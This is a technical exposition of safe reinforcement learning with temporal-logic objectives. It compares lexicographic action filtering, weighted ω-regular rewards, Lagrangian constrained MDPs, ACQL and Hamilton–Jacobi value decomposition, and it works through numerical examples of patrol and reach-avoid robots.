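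This works only for what Kazemi and colleagues call absolute liveness properties, which stay true when any finite stretch of behaviour is added before the run. A satisfiable formula φ is an absolute liveness property if it is equivalent to F φ. GF goal and FG goal qualify, but G ¬hazard does not, because a single hazard at the start makes it false whatever follows. One can always replace φ with F φ, but the patrol robot's task then becomes F(G ¬hazard and GF goal), which allows any finite number of collisions before the robot starts to patrol safely.

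## Ranking or constraining the channels instead of adding them

A single reward for the whole formula gives no credit for staying safe when the goal is out of reach, and in a weighted sum, goal reward can offset safety violations. Ranking the objectives lexicographically avoids both problems. The agent first keeps only the actions that are best for safety. Among those, it keeps the ones that are best for the liveness task, and from these it picks the one with the highest ordinary reward, such as a reward for saving energy.

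### Three channels in order

*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) presents a method for learning such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The designer supplies an LTL formula for safety, another for the task, and an ordinary reward. The method combines the environment with one automaton per formula and learns three value functions.

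| Channel | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | r₁ while the safety formula is unviolated, otherwise 0 | 1 − r₁ |
| Task | r₂ in accepting states, otherwise 0 | 1 − r₂ in accepting states, 1 − r₂² elsewhere |
| Ordinary reward | the designer's reward | γ |

On the safety channel, a run that stays safe forever has value 1, and a run that first violates the formula at step T has value 1 − (1 − r₁)ᵀ. As r₁ shrinks, the expected value approaches the probability of never violating the formula. But with r₁ = 0.0001, a run that fails at step 10,000 has value 0.63, so discounting can understate late violations here too. The task channel is the two-discount surrogate reward with a single parameter. Its ratio ρ equals r₂, so shrinking r₂ moves both discounts towards 1 at the right relative rates.

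In each state, the agent then chooses an action in three steps.

1. Keep every action whose safety value is within τ₁ of the highest.
2. Among these, keep every action whose task value is within τ₂ of the highest.
3. With probability 1 − v, take the remaining action with the highest ordinary value. Otherwise pick one of the remaining actions at random.

The random choice in step 3 stops the agent from putting off the task forever, but it reduces the ordinary reward the agent earns. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the task requires the agent to keep returning to another state that gives no reward. The agent always earns more by visiting the second state less often, so no policy is best, though a smaller v reduces the loss. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore aim for a policy within a chosen distance of the best possible reward.

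The Bellman equation for the task values must also take its maximum over only the safest actions, because the agent will be limited to those actions later. A maximum over all actions would include the value of actions that step 1 forbids, which is the own-best mistake again. With this restriction and exact ties, each channel can have its own discount without the work-and-play conflict. The set of safest actions depends only on the state, so the task channel's problem is an ordinary one with fewer actions.

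Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the method converges to a near-optimal policy in any finite environment if r₁, r₂, τ₁, τ₂ and v are small enough and the agent keeps trying every action while its step sizes and exploration rate shrink. How small the parameters must be depends on the environment. The tolerance τ₁ must be below the smallest real difference in safety between a best action and a worse one, and r₁ must be small enough that discounting doesn't distort that difference.

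They tested the method on a 5 × 6 grid where the agent slips sideways on 20 per cent of its moves. The safety formula forbids spending two consecutive steps in one marked cell. The task is to settle in the right-hand part of the grid and keep returning to a certain cell there. Two routes lead to it.

| Route | Best probability of safety | Best probability of the task | Best probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
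| Through the marked cell | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between cells the agent cannot leave | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas takes the first route. With safety ranked first, the agent learned the second route after about 131,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. From the rewarding cell, it earned an ordinary return of about 85 out of a possible 88. However, a weighted sum of the two probabilities would also select the second route if safety had more than 1.8 times the weight of the task. The grid shows that the priorities matter, but a designer who knew these numbers could express those priorities with weights instead of a ranking.

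### Near-ties and tiny risks

Learned values are rarely exact. Suppose waiting and moving towards the goal are both perfectly safe, but the learned safety values are 1.000 for waiting and 0.997 for moving. With no tolerance, this error of 0.003 makes the agent discard the move without comparing the two actions' task values.

A tolerance fixes this if the errors are small enough. Let e be the largest error in any safety value and g the real gap between the safest actions and the next best. Two equally safe actions can appear to differ by as much as 2e, so τ must be at least 2e. A worse action can appear only g − 2e below the best, so τ must also be less than g − 2e. Both conditions can hold only if e is less than g/4. For a gap of 0.05, every safety value has to be accurate to within 0.0125.

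Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for a broader family of ranked learners under a similar condition, in which τ is positive but smaller than every difference between two actions' values. No τ can literally satisfy this when two actions tie exactly, which is when a second channel matters, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest non-zero difference. They acknowledge that a designer generally can't know this limit in advance.

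Even with perfect estimates, strict ranking makes the robot wait for ever if waiting is slightly safer than heading for the goal. Reducing the accident risk of the long route from 0.05 to 0.001 would not change this, however valuable the goal. Skalse and colleagues saw a similar result in GridNav, a grid with a goal and unsafe squares where a random push moves the agent on 10 per cent of steps. Their ranked Q-learner was the safest algorithm in the comparison but earned no reward. They do not analyse the cause, but a strict ranking would produce this outcome if every route to the goal carries some risk.

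The opposite problem appeared in a simulated road junction with dense traffic. No algorithm learned to collide much less often than a random driver, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. That description seems generous for a safety objective, since an agent that has not learned which actions avoid a collision should probably stop the car, whereas a ranking lets the goal channel determine the action.

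### What a tolerance costs

A larger tolerance would let the robot move, since an action with a 0.001 risk passes the first filter when τ₁ is 0.01. But the agent applies the tolerance separately at each step. Suppose each move by a patrol robot has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, while waiting has none. Each move is only 0.01 less safe than waiting, so it passes every time. After 100 moves, the chance of an accident has reached 63 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the robot keeps moving. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss on the first channel is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1.

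*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of tolerance:

- Absolute slack accepts every action within a fixed distance of the best, as above.
- An absolute threshold treats all values above a fixed level as equal. With a level of 0.95, actions with safety values of 0.96 and 1 tie.
- Relative slack accepts values above a fixed fraction of the best one.

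The threshold also applies at every step. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses a threshold, warns that the method suits only problems that can tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. Relative slack can fail with penalties because, if the best safety value is 0, any percentage of it is also 0, which leaves no tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example where the best value on the first channel is 0 and a fixed margin of 0.3 leaves two actions to compare on the second channel.

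According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. A designer who adds a tolerance to get the robot moving has accepted a trade-off. The tolerance works as an exchange rate between the objectives, but it is hard to interpret because its total effect depends on how many steps the robot takes.

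### Several automaton tasks in one reward

Filtering actions also becomes difficult when the designer ranks several tasks that never end. If a robot at the centre of a corridor has to keep visiting both ends, its best move depends on which end it visited last, so it has to remember that. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) supplies this memory and turns the whole problem into one reward. ω-regular tasks are those that Büchi automata can express, which include every LTL formula.

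The construction joins the environment to one automaton per task and adds a tracker with one bit per task. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when its automaton makes an accepting transition. The agent also has an extra action, "cash in", which resets all the bits to 0. Each time the agent cashes in, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and pays a weighted sum of the bits that were set. Since a payment comes only at the end of a run, the agent does best to wait until it has set every bit that it can keep setting. As ζ approaches 1, the expected payment approaches

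f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ,

where pᵢ is the probability of satisfying task i and fᵢ is its weight.

To turn a ranking into weights, let d be the smallest non-zero difference in any task's probability between two deterministic, memoryless policies on the product. There are finitely many such policies, so d is above 0. If each weight is at least 1 + 1/d times the next, a loss of d on one task outweighs any gain on all lower-ranked tasks combined. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for the weighted sum is then also the best for the ranking.

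The designer does not know d and has to guess the factor. In the three-route robot example, suppose safety has weight f and reaching the goal has weight 1. Waiting scores f, and the long route scores 0.95f + 0.95. The robot takes the long route with f = 10, the default in the experiments, and waits with f = 20, which some of the experiments used. A finite f therefore also acts as a tolerance, but it applies to the probability for the whole run, so the risk cannot build up unnoticed from step to step.

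Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on several small models. In the grid examples, the robot moves one or two cells at random, so it may overshoot into a dangerous cell. The last column gives the learned probabilities in order of priority.

| Model | Priorities, highest first | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | keep visiting four cells, avoid danger, keep recharging | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 × 4 grid | avoid danger, keep visiting four cells, keep recharging | 1, 0, 1 |
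| 5 × 5 grid | keep visiting four cells, avoid danger, keep recharging | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 × 7 grid | keep visiting one of two pairs of cells, avoid danger, recharge once | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 × 7 grid | avoid danger, keep visiting one of two pairs of cells, recharge once | 1, 0.5, 0 |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the robot fails completely at whichever objective is ranked second. Every round of visits carries some risk, so a robot that patrols forever eventually enters danger, and a robot that is certain to avoid danger cannot patrol. On the 5 × 5 grid, the robot has enough room to do both. In the first ordering on the 4 × 7 grid, the robot recharges only on runs where it has already entered a dangerous cell, because the safety objective has already failed and recharging cannot make it worse.

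The largest ranked example was a drone-planning model with 11,448 states and a product of 732,672 states. In about a minute and a half, Q-learning found a policy that satisfied both tasks with probability 1. In the seven bridges of Königsberg puzzle, with seven equally weighted tasks, the learned policy crossed six bridges exactly once, the most possible. Each experiment in the main set took under four minutes, although Hahn and colleagues tuned the learning parameters by hand for each model. All of these experiments used table-based learning, without neural networks.

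Weighting or ranking separate probabilities still doesn't capture whether the successes happen in the same run, so the two coin-tossing policies from the section on unequal discounts also tie here. If the designer wants safe arrival, ¬hazard U goal must be a separate task.

### A limit on the total cost

A constrained MDP limits the total risk directly. Let J_r(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected discounted cost. The agent must

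maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ L,

where L is the designer's limit. The usual method attaches a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the cost and maximises

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − L).

After each improvement of the policy, the algorithm updates the price to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − L)),

with a small step size η. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The algorithm thus searches for the weight c that a designer would otherwise set by hand.

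In this example, the three-route robot has a goal discount of 0.999, the cost is the undiscounted probability of a violation, L = 0.05 and η = 0.1. We assume the agent finds the best route for the current Lagrange multiplier before each update.

| Policy update | Price λ | Best route | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.095 | short | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.19 | long | 0 |

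The long route meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier stays at 0.19 and training converges. The robot drives through the hazard in the first two rounds because a multiplier does not make the training process safe.

If the limit is instead 0.02, the long route's risk of 0.05 exceeds it by 0.03, so the Lagrange multiplier rises by only 0.003 per update. The robot keeps taking the long route for about 6,000 updates, until the multiplier passes 18.07 and waiting becomes better. The multiplier then falls, the robot goes back to the long route, and the two policies alternate. The correct solution is to take the long route with probability 0.4 and otherwise wait. Training matches this on average, but the final policy either waits forever or takes the long route every time, which exceeds the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound.

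Skalse and colleagues use a multiplier to learn a ranking, which removes the need to choose L. Their policy-gradient method first optimises the safety channel and records the level k it reaches. It then improves the second channel subject to the safety score staying above k − τ. The small slack τ ensures that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, a requirement called Slater's condition. This slack shrinks to zero during training and, unlike the tolerance in the action filter, applies to the policy's whole return. In GridNav, both versions of this method earned more reward than any of the constrained algorithms in the comparison and were about as safe as two of them.

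When the cost and the reward have different discounts, a policy that is certain to enter the hazard can satisfy the constraint and return more than a safe one. Suppose the cost limit is L = 0.05, the goal discount is 0.999 and the cost discount is 0.9. The robot can wait for 28 steps and then take the short route. It enters the hazard at step 29, at a discounted cost of 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, which is below the limit. It reaches the goal at step 30 for a return of 0.970, compared with 0.904 for the long route. If the robot solves the problem again at every step with the limit reset, it keeps waiting and never leaves.

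For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian objective is the earlier weighted sum with two discounts, so the best policy may again need to keep track of time. If the cost is undiscounted, waiting no longer reduces the penalty for a violation. If the cost discount is above the goal discount, delay loses the robot more reward than it saves in cost, but the goal's discounted value also shrinks faster than the cost's, so the robot may give up on distant goals.

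### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

A discounted sum of costs is also an indirect measure of whether a violation will ever happen. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, NeurIPS 2025) replaces it with the lowest safety margin the agent will reach, and lets the safety rule change with the stage of the task.

The method starts from a temporal-logic formula in which each proposition has a numerical robustness score, such as the distance to an obstacle. It translates the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton and sorts the transitions out of each automaton state:

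- Transitions into a trap define the safety condition. If entering region u leads to the trap, the condition for that stage is to stay out of u.
- The other transitions define progress, and the method reads the current subgoals from them.

For the task "reach g₁ or g₂ without entering u, then reach g₃", the first stage has the subgoals g₁ and g₂ and the safety condition ¬u. The second stage has the subgoal g₃ and no safety condition, so the agent may then enter u.

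The agent learns two value functions. The progress value Qʳ is an ordinary discounted return with a reward of 1 in accepting states. Because this reward is rare, ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as if the place it ended up had been its subgoal. The safety value Qᶜ moves towards the target

γᶜ min{ c, Qᶜ(s′, a′) } + (1 − γᶜ)c,

where c is the current margin, negative during a violation, and γᶜ is a separate safety discount. The agent takes the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above 0. If there are none, it takes the safest action.

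The fixed threshold of 0 helps with both hard cases for ranking. Passing half a metre from a wall and waiting two metres away both count as safe, so the robot doesn't stay at home for a slightly better margin. An error in Qᶜ matters only when Qᶜ is close to 0.

Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence for finite environments when γᶜ rises to 1 more slowly than the two value functions are learned. In the experiments, γᶜ started at 0.80 and stopped at 0.98. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable violation k steps ahead and −1 from then on. The update then gives a safety value of 1 − 2(γᶜ)ᵏ. At γᶜ = 0.98, this is positive when k is 35 or more, so the agent would classify the state as safe even though a violation is unavoidable. This is less of a problem when obstacles come into range gradually and the robot can still steer around them. The method can also accept a substantial risk of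 violation, because it constrains the *expected* lowest margin. For example, a 40 per cent chance of −1 and a 60 per cent chance of 1 give an expected lowest margin of 0.2, which satisfies the constraint.

The main tests used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each used 5 million training interactions and five random seeds. The comparison methods were the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns one policy per subgoal and penalises unsafe steps, and a reward-machine method that ends a run after a violation. The table gives success rates in per cent for the point mass, quadcopter and ant, in that order.

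| Task | ACQL | LOF | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| One goal, fixed hazard | 100 / 95.0 / 85.0 | 0 / 15.0 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Two goals, hazard ends after the first | 60.0 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Repeated loop, fixed hazard | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

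LOF was about as successful as ACQL when there was no hazard, but neither comparison method exceeded 15 per cent success when there was one. ACQL was less reliable than its averages suggest. Its 60 per cent success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what three runs at 100 per cent and two at 0 would give. For the loop, success meant staying safe and completing at least one round in 1,000 steps, which is a much weaker test than patrolling for ever.

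Manganaris and colleagues left out standard constrained methods because those assume that the safety rule never changes. But the rule doesn't change in the task with one goal and a fixed hazard, so they could have included a constrained baseline there. They did test ACQL with a discounted sum of costs in place of the lowest margin, which partly substitutes for that baseline. Even with the best of four cost limits, average success on tasks with a hazard fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent. Removing hindsight replay reduced success from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent across all tasks except the loop, so a large part of ACQL's advantage comes from how it learns to reach goals.

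They also trained a policy for a robot arm to reach three points in order inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then worked on the real arm, for which they report no success rate.

ACQL cannot handle tasks such as FG goal, which deterministic Büchi automata cannot express. Its progress value also depends only on the current subgoals, so in the task with g₁, g₂ and g₃, the agent heads for whichever of g₁ and g₂ is easier to reach, even if g₃ is close to the other one.

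## Exact decomposition of temporal-logic value functions

ACQL measures safety by the worst margin on a run and progress by a discounted sum of rewards. Exact decomposition uses maxima and minima for both. It gives each run a single score for the whole formula, then breaks the best achievable score into the values of simple reach and avoid tasks.

### The robustness score

A robustness score is a number that is non-negative when a run satisfies a formula and negative when it does not. The designer first gives each proposition a function of the state. Here r(x) is at least 0 inside the goal and q(x) is at least 0 outside the hazard. These functions can be distances, or simply 1 and −1. The score of a formula at step t then follows from the scores of its parts:

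- ¬p scores minus the score of p.
- "p and p′" scores the smaller of the two scores, and "p or p′" the larger.
- X p, "next p", scores whatever p scores one step later.
- F p scores the highest value of p from step t on, and G p the lowest.
- For p U p′, take each step τ from t on and find the smaller of two numbers, the score of p′ at τ and the lowest score of p from t to τ. The formula scores the highest result over all τ.

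For example, suppose a run has these scores:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal score r | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Safety margin q | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

F r scores 2 and G q scores −1, so F r ∧ G q (∧ is "and") scores −1. But q U r scores 0.5, because the run reaches the goal at step 2 and its lowest margin up to then is 0.5. The later collision does not count because the reach-avoid task ends at the goal. U here requires q to hold at the arrival step too, a convention from control theory that Sharpless and colleagues follow. Standard LTL requires q to hold only before arrival.

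The value V[p](x) is the highest score for p that any sequence of actions can achieve from state x. For now, the environment is deterministic, so action a in state x always leads to the same next state f(x, a).

### Bellman equations with maxima and minima

Let V⁺(x) be the best value one step ahead, the maximum over actions a of V(f(x, a)). The value of the avoid task G q satisfies

V(x) = min{ q(x), V⁺(x) },

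since the worst margin is either the present one or a later one. The value of the reach-avoid task q U r satisfies

V(x) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), V⁺(x) } }.

The agent can accept the current goal score or continue to seek a better one. In both cases, the current margin limits the result. These equations come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a controller can reach a target or avoid an obstacle.

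Without a discount, the equations can have false solutions. For a robot that can only sit in a safe place outside the goal, with r = −1 and q = 1, the reach-avoid equation becomes V = min{1, max{−1, V}}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. The discounted forms mix the present score into every update:

avoid: V = (1 − γ)q + γ min{ q, V⁺ }

reach-avoid: V = (1 − γ)min{ r, q } + γ min{ q, max{ r, V⁺ } }

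For the stationary robot, the only solution is now −1. Taking a minimum or maximum never widens the gap between two estimates of V, so each update still shrinks that gap by at least a factor of γ. Hsu and colleagues proved that the discounted reach-avoid value converges to the true value as γ approaches 1.

Discounting matters here too. Suppose r is 1 in the goal and −1 elsewhere, q is 1 everywhere, and the goal is n steps away. At the goal, the discounted value is 1. At each step further away,

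Vₙ = −(1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁, so Vₙ + 1 = γ(Vₙ₋₁ + 1) and Vₙ = 2γⁿ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.01 for n = 68 and just below 0 for n = 69. The robot still heads for the goal, because nearer states have higher values, but anyone who reads a negative value as "impossible" would wrongly conclude that the robot can't reach a goal 69 safe steps away. With γ = 0.999, the value first becomes negative at n = 693.

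The avoid equation, which ACQL also uses for its safety value, has the opposite error. At γ = 0.99, a state from which a crash is unavoidable looks safe when the crash is 69 or more steps away.

The formula fixes only the sign of each score, so the designer can reduce the problem for goals by changing the −1 outside the goal to −0.01. The value becomes 1.01γⁿ − 0.01, which stays positive up to n = 459 at γ = 0.99. But an unreachable goal then has a value of −0.01, and overestimating that value by more than 0.01 would make the goal look reachable.

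### Splitting the formula does not split the value

For any single run, the score of F r ∧ G q is the smaller of the scores of F r and G q, but V[F r ∧ G q] is not always the smaller of V[F r] and V[G q]. The robot example shows this when the long route is closed, so that the robot can only wait or drive through the hazard.

| Plan | F goal | G ¬hazard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | −1 | 1 | −1 |
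| Short route | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best of the two | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The robot can reach the goal and it can stay safe, so both separate values are 1. No plan does both, so the value of the whole task is −1. In general,

V[F r ∧ G q] ≤ min{ V[F r], V[G q] },

because the right-hand side may use a different plan for each part. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a canoeist who can stay on the bank or cross the river and hit a rock. Own-best updates make the same mistake with sums.

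### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

An aircraft that enters its target airspace in a dive it cannot pull out of satisfies ¬crash U target, but not F target ∧ G ¬crash. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the second, stronger task "reach-always-avoid" and shows how to compute its value exactly.

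The derivation splits a run at the step τ at which it reaches the goal. The lowest margin on the whole run is the smaller of the lowest margin up to τ and the lowest margin from τ on. The score of F r ∧ G q is therefore the maximum over τ of

min{ r(x_τ), lowest q up to τ, lowest q from τ on }.

The actions before τ determine x_τ and the first two terms. The later actions affect only the last term, so the agent can choose them purely for safety. The best it can then achieve is V[G q](x_τ), the avoid value at x_τ. This leaves

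min{ r(x_τ), V[G q](x_τ), lowest q up to τ },

which the agent maximises over τ and the earlier actions. That is a reach-avoid problem whose target score is min{r, V[G q]}. So one can solve the avoid problem, build the new target from its value, and solve the reach-avoid problem. In the dive, V[G q] is negative, and entering the airspace no longer counts as reaching the target.

With a discount, errors in the avoid value carry over to the new target. At γ = 0.99, if the dive ends in a crash 69 or more steps later, the avoid value is positive and the target accepts the dive.

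Two goals in either order work the same way. The agent solves a reach problem for each goal, then a third one with the target score

max{ min{r₁, V[F r₂]}, min{r₂, V[F r₁]} }.

Suppose goal 1 lies in a pit that the robot cannot leave. In the pit, V[F r₂] is −1, so reaching goal 1 first does not count. At goal 2, V[F r₁] is 1, so the robot goes to goal 2 first and then enters the pit.

The policy needs some memory, because the right action can depend on what the agent has already achieved. For example, a robot may have to drive over a traffic cone to reach its target, but once it has reached the target, it gains nothing by hitting the cone. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the best goal score and the worst margin so far. They prove that a policy with this memory does as well as the best possible sequence of actions.

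### Four rules for larger formulas

*Bellman Value Decomposition* extends this argument to larger formulas. Let v[p] be a new proposition whose score in state x is V[p](x), so that it holds wherever p is achievable. Sharpless and colleagues give four rules:

1. **Until:** V[p U p′] = V[p U v[p′]].
2. **Or:** V[p or p′] = max{ V[p], V[p′] }.
3. **Restricted "and":** V[p ∧ p′] = min{ V[p], V[p′] }, provided that no action can change the score of p.
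4. **Next:** V[X p] = V[X v[p]], which is the best value of p one step ahead.

Every value is a maximum over actions, and each rule moves that maximum further into the formula. The maximum can always move inside another maximum, such as "or" or the choice of τ in "until". It can move inside a minimum only if the actions affect just one side, which is why the rule for "and" has a condition. A proposition about the current state meets this condition because no action can change whether it holds.

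For example, the until rule can be used to solve FG q ("eventually stay in q forever") by first computing the avoid value V[G q] and then solving a reach problem with that value as its target score.

The theorem allows any formula on the left of U, but the until rule can fail if that formula looks into the future. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where one road leads to a charger and the other to the goal, with no way back from either. The task (F charger) U (X goal) is impossible because it requires the robot to take both roads. But v[X goal] holds at the fork, since the robot *could* go to the goal next. If the robot drives to the charger, it satisfies (F charger) U v[X goal]. The theorems below avoid this problem because they have only conditions on the current state to the left of U.

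### Several goals in any order

Suppose the agent must reach N goals in any order. Condition qᵢ must hold until it reaches goal i, and a further condition q must hold for ever:

p = (q₁ U r₁) ∧ … ∧ (q_N U r_N) ∧ G q.

The rules do not apply to this directly, because the actions affect every part. But one of the goals has to come first. Until then all the conditions must hold, and from then on the agent must satisfy what remains of the formula. Let p₋ᵢ be p without its i-th "until" part. Then p is equivalent to

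(q₁ ∧ … ∧ q_N ∧ q) U ( (r₁ ∧ p₋₁) or … or (r_N ∧ p₋N) ).

The until rule now turns the right-hand side into a value, the "or" rule splits it into N values, and the restricted "and" rule separates each rᵢ from p₋ᵢ. The result is a single reach-avoid problem. Its margin is the smallest of all the margins, and its target score is the maximum over i of min{rᵢ, V[p₋ᵢ]}. The agent should therefore go to a goal from which it can still complete the rest of the task.

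Applying the theorem again to each V[p₋ᵢ] gives a graph of values. For goals a and b and the condition "safe", the graph has four values.

| Value | Equation | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| V[G safe] | avoid | none |
| V[F a ∧ G safe] | reach-avoid | min{ a, V[G safe] } |
| V[F b ∧ G safe] | reach-avoid | min{ b, V[G safe] } |
| V[F a ∧ F b ∧ G safe] | reach-avoid | max{ min{a, V[F b ∧ G safe]}, min{b, V[F a ∧ G safe]} } |

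For N goals, the graph needs one value for each set of goals still to reach, or 2^N in total. Ten goals need 1,024 values, far fewer than the 3.6 million possible orders, but 20 goals need over a million. If the task fixes the order, N + 1 values are enough.

### Goals that recur

The patrol robot must always avoid the hazard and keep returning to the goal. With the definition of U used here, its task is p = G(q U r), which is equivalent to

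q U (r ∧ X p).

The robot must reach the goal safely and then be able to do the whole task again from the next step. The rules give V[p] = V[q U (r ∧ X v[p])], so the value appears in its own target.

This equation is true but does not determine the value. With scores of 1 and −1, the guess V = −1 everywhere always satisfies it, because using −1 as the value after the next visit gives −1 for the present visit too. One way to find the right solution is to count visits, starting with V₀ = ∞ and computing each Vₖ₊₁ by putting Vₖ into the target. Vₖ is then non-negative exactly where the robot can complete k visits. For example, a robot with fuel for three visits has positive V₁, V₂ and V₃, but a negative V₄. Sharpless and colleagues prove that these values converge to V[p] when the state space is finite, though they consider the procedure impractical in general.

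With several recurring goals, the values form a loop. For goals a and b, the robot safely reaches a, then b, then a again, and so on. The order does not affect the undiscounted value because the robot must visit each goal infinitely often, so N recurring goals need only N values.

The usual discounted reach-avoid equation does not work here. Its target score appears in both the (1 − γ) term and the γ term, and the target now contains the unknown value. An error in the value can therefore return at full size, since (1 − γ) + γ = 1. Sharpless and colleagues replace it with the Reach-Avoid-Loop equation,

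Vᵢ = (1 − γ)min{ rᵢ, q } + γ min{ q, max{ min{rᵢ, V⁺ᵢ₊₁}, V⁺ᵢ } },

where q is the smallest of the margins and goal 1 follows goal N. The unknown values now appear only in the γ term, so repeated updates converge to a unique solution.

The same theorem states that this solution tends to the true value as γ approaches 1. For the equation as printed, a simple loop contradicts this. With one goal, Vᵢ₊₁ and Vᵢ are the same function. Since min{r, V⁺} is never more than V⁺, the inner maximum is just V⁺. On a safe run with q = 1, the equation reduces to

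V = (1 − γ)r + γV⁺,

which is an ordinary discounted sum of r multiplied by 1 − γ. Take a safe loop of three states with scores of 1 at the goal and −1 at the other two. The robot visits the goal for ever, so the true value is 1. But the equation gives the goal state −0.327 at γ = 0.99, and its value tends to −1/3, the average score per step. With two goals visited in turn, d steps apart, the limit is 2/d − 1, which is negative when d is 3 or more.

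The ranking can still be right when the scores are 1 and −1. A patrol that returns every ten steps has a limit of −0.8, which is above the limit of −1 for a run that eventually stops returning. Graded scores can make the ranking wrong, because a robot parked just outside the goal with a score of −0.5 at every step would rank above that patrol, although it never reaches the goal. Sharpless and colleagues note that discounting favours shorter loops, and this calculation shows that the preference remains in the limit. Raising the score outside the goal to just below 0 restores the correct sign, but the designer has to know roughly how long the loop is.

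### Learning the whole graph at once

For small problems, one can solve the graph from the bottom up, finishing each value before using it in the next. For larger ones, both learning algorithms train all the values together.

DOHJ-PPO, from the 2025 paper by Sharpless and colleagues, is a version of PPO for the two-objective tasks. In reach-always-avoid, it trains one policy and critic for the avoid problem and another pair for the full task. The full task's target uses the avoid critic's current estimate while that critic is still learning. DOHJ-PPO starts the avoid policy's runs from states that the full-task policy has visited, because the avoid policy could otherwise spend its training in a remote safe region where its estimates would be of no use to the full task.

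Separate networks become impractical when the graph has many values. VDPPO, from the 2026 paper by Sharpless and colleagues, uses one small network for all the values and another for all the policies. Each network receives the state together with a label for the value in question. Training works as follows:

1. A program called valtr rewrites the formula and builds the graph.
2. The agent collects runs for every value in the graph, using the current policy for that value.
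3. The algorithm computes a training target for each value from its own discounted equation (avoid, reach-avoid or Reach-Avoid-Loop). Where the equation refers to another value in the graph, it uses the network's current estimate.
4. PPO improves each policy using these targets.

Suppose the robot is at goal a, and the network estimates V[F b ∧ G safe] to be 0.6 there. The target score for the two-goal task is then min{1, 0.6} = 0.6. If the estimate falls to −0.4, reaching a no longer counts as progress, and the robot learns to look for another way. In the researchers' own comparison, sharing the networks barely reduced performance.

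Each value is defined on the assumption that the agent will devote all its later actions to one remaining task. This assumption caused the own-best failure, but it is correct here because the two-goal value uses V[F b ∧ G safe] only for the moment when the agent reaches a, after which the agent pursues only that task. The trained agent starts with the policy for the full formula and switches to the policy for the remaining formula each time it completes a part.

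### A correct value can still postpone the goal

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that a perfect value function is not enough to choose good actions. In its example, an agent can move to state 0 or state 1 at every step and must eventually reach state 1. In state 0, moving to state 1 has value 1, but so does staying, because the agent can still move at the next step. An agent that always breaks this tie by staying never reaches state 1. Hahn and colleagues found the same problem with surrogate rewards at γ = 1. In both cases, a discount breaks the tie, but the margin may be too small to learn.

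To solve this, So and colleagues give the agent a deadline. From the history so far, the agent finds the smallest number of steps within which it can achieve the best possible score. It then acts greedily for the task with that deadline, counting down the remaining steps. In the example, the deadline from state 0 is one step, so staying fails and the agent moves. When the agent completes the "until" part, it switches to the policy for whatever the formula requires next.

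The agent can decide when to switch without computing the deadline, by tracking the lowest margin so far and switching as soon as going on cannot improve the total score. In another version by So and colleagues, the agent remembers only whether it has switched. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 1, the goal at the agent's current position scores 1, and a goal further on scores 3. The total cannot exceed 1, so an agent that tracks the margin switches immediately. An agent that remembers only whether it has switched may go on to the further goal, which takes longer but gives the same total. For recurring goals, the policy visits the goals in a fixed order and treats each leg as a new "until" task.

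They prove that these policies are optimal if the propositions take only finitely many scores, such as 1 and −1. Without this assumption, a robot might get ever closer to the best score without reaching it, so there would be no best step at which to stop. The main version is also optimal from any history, even one in which something else controlled the robot.

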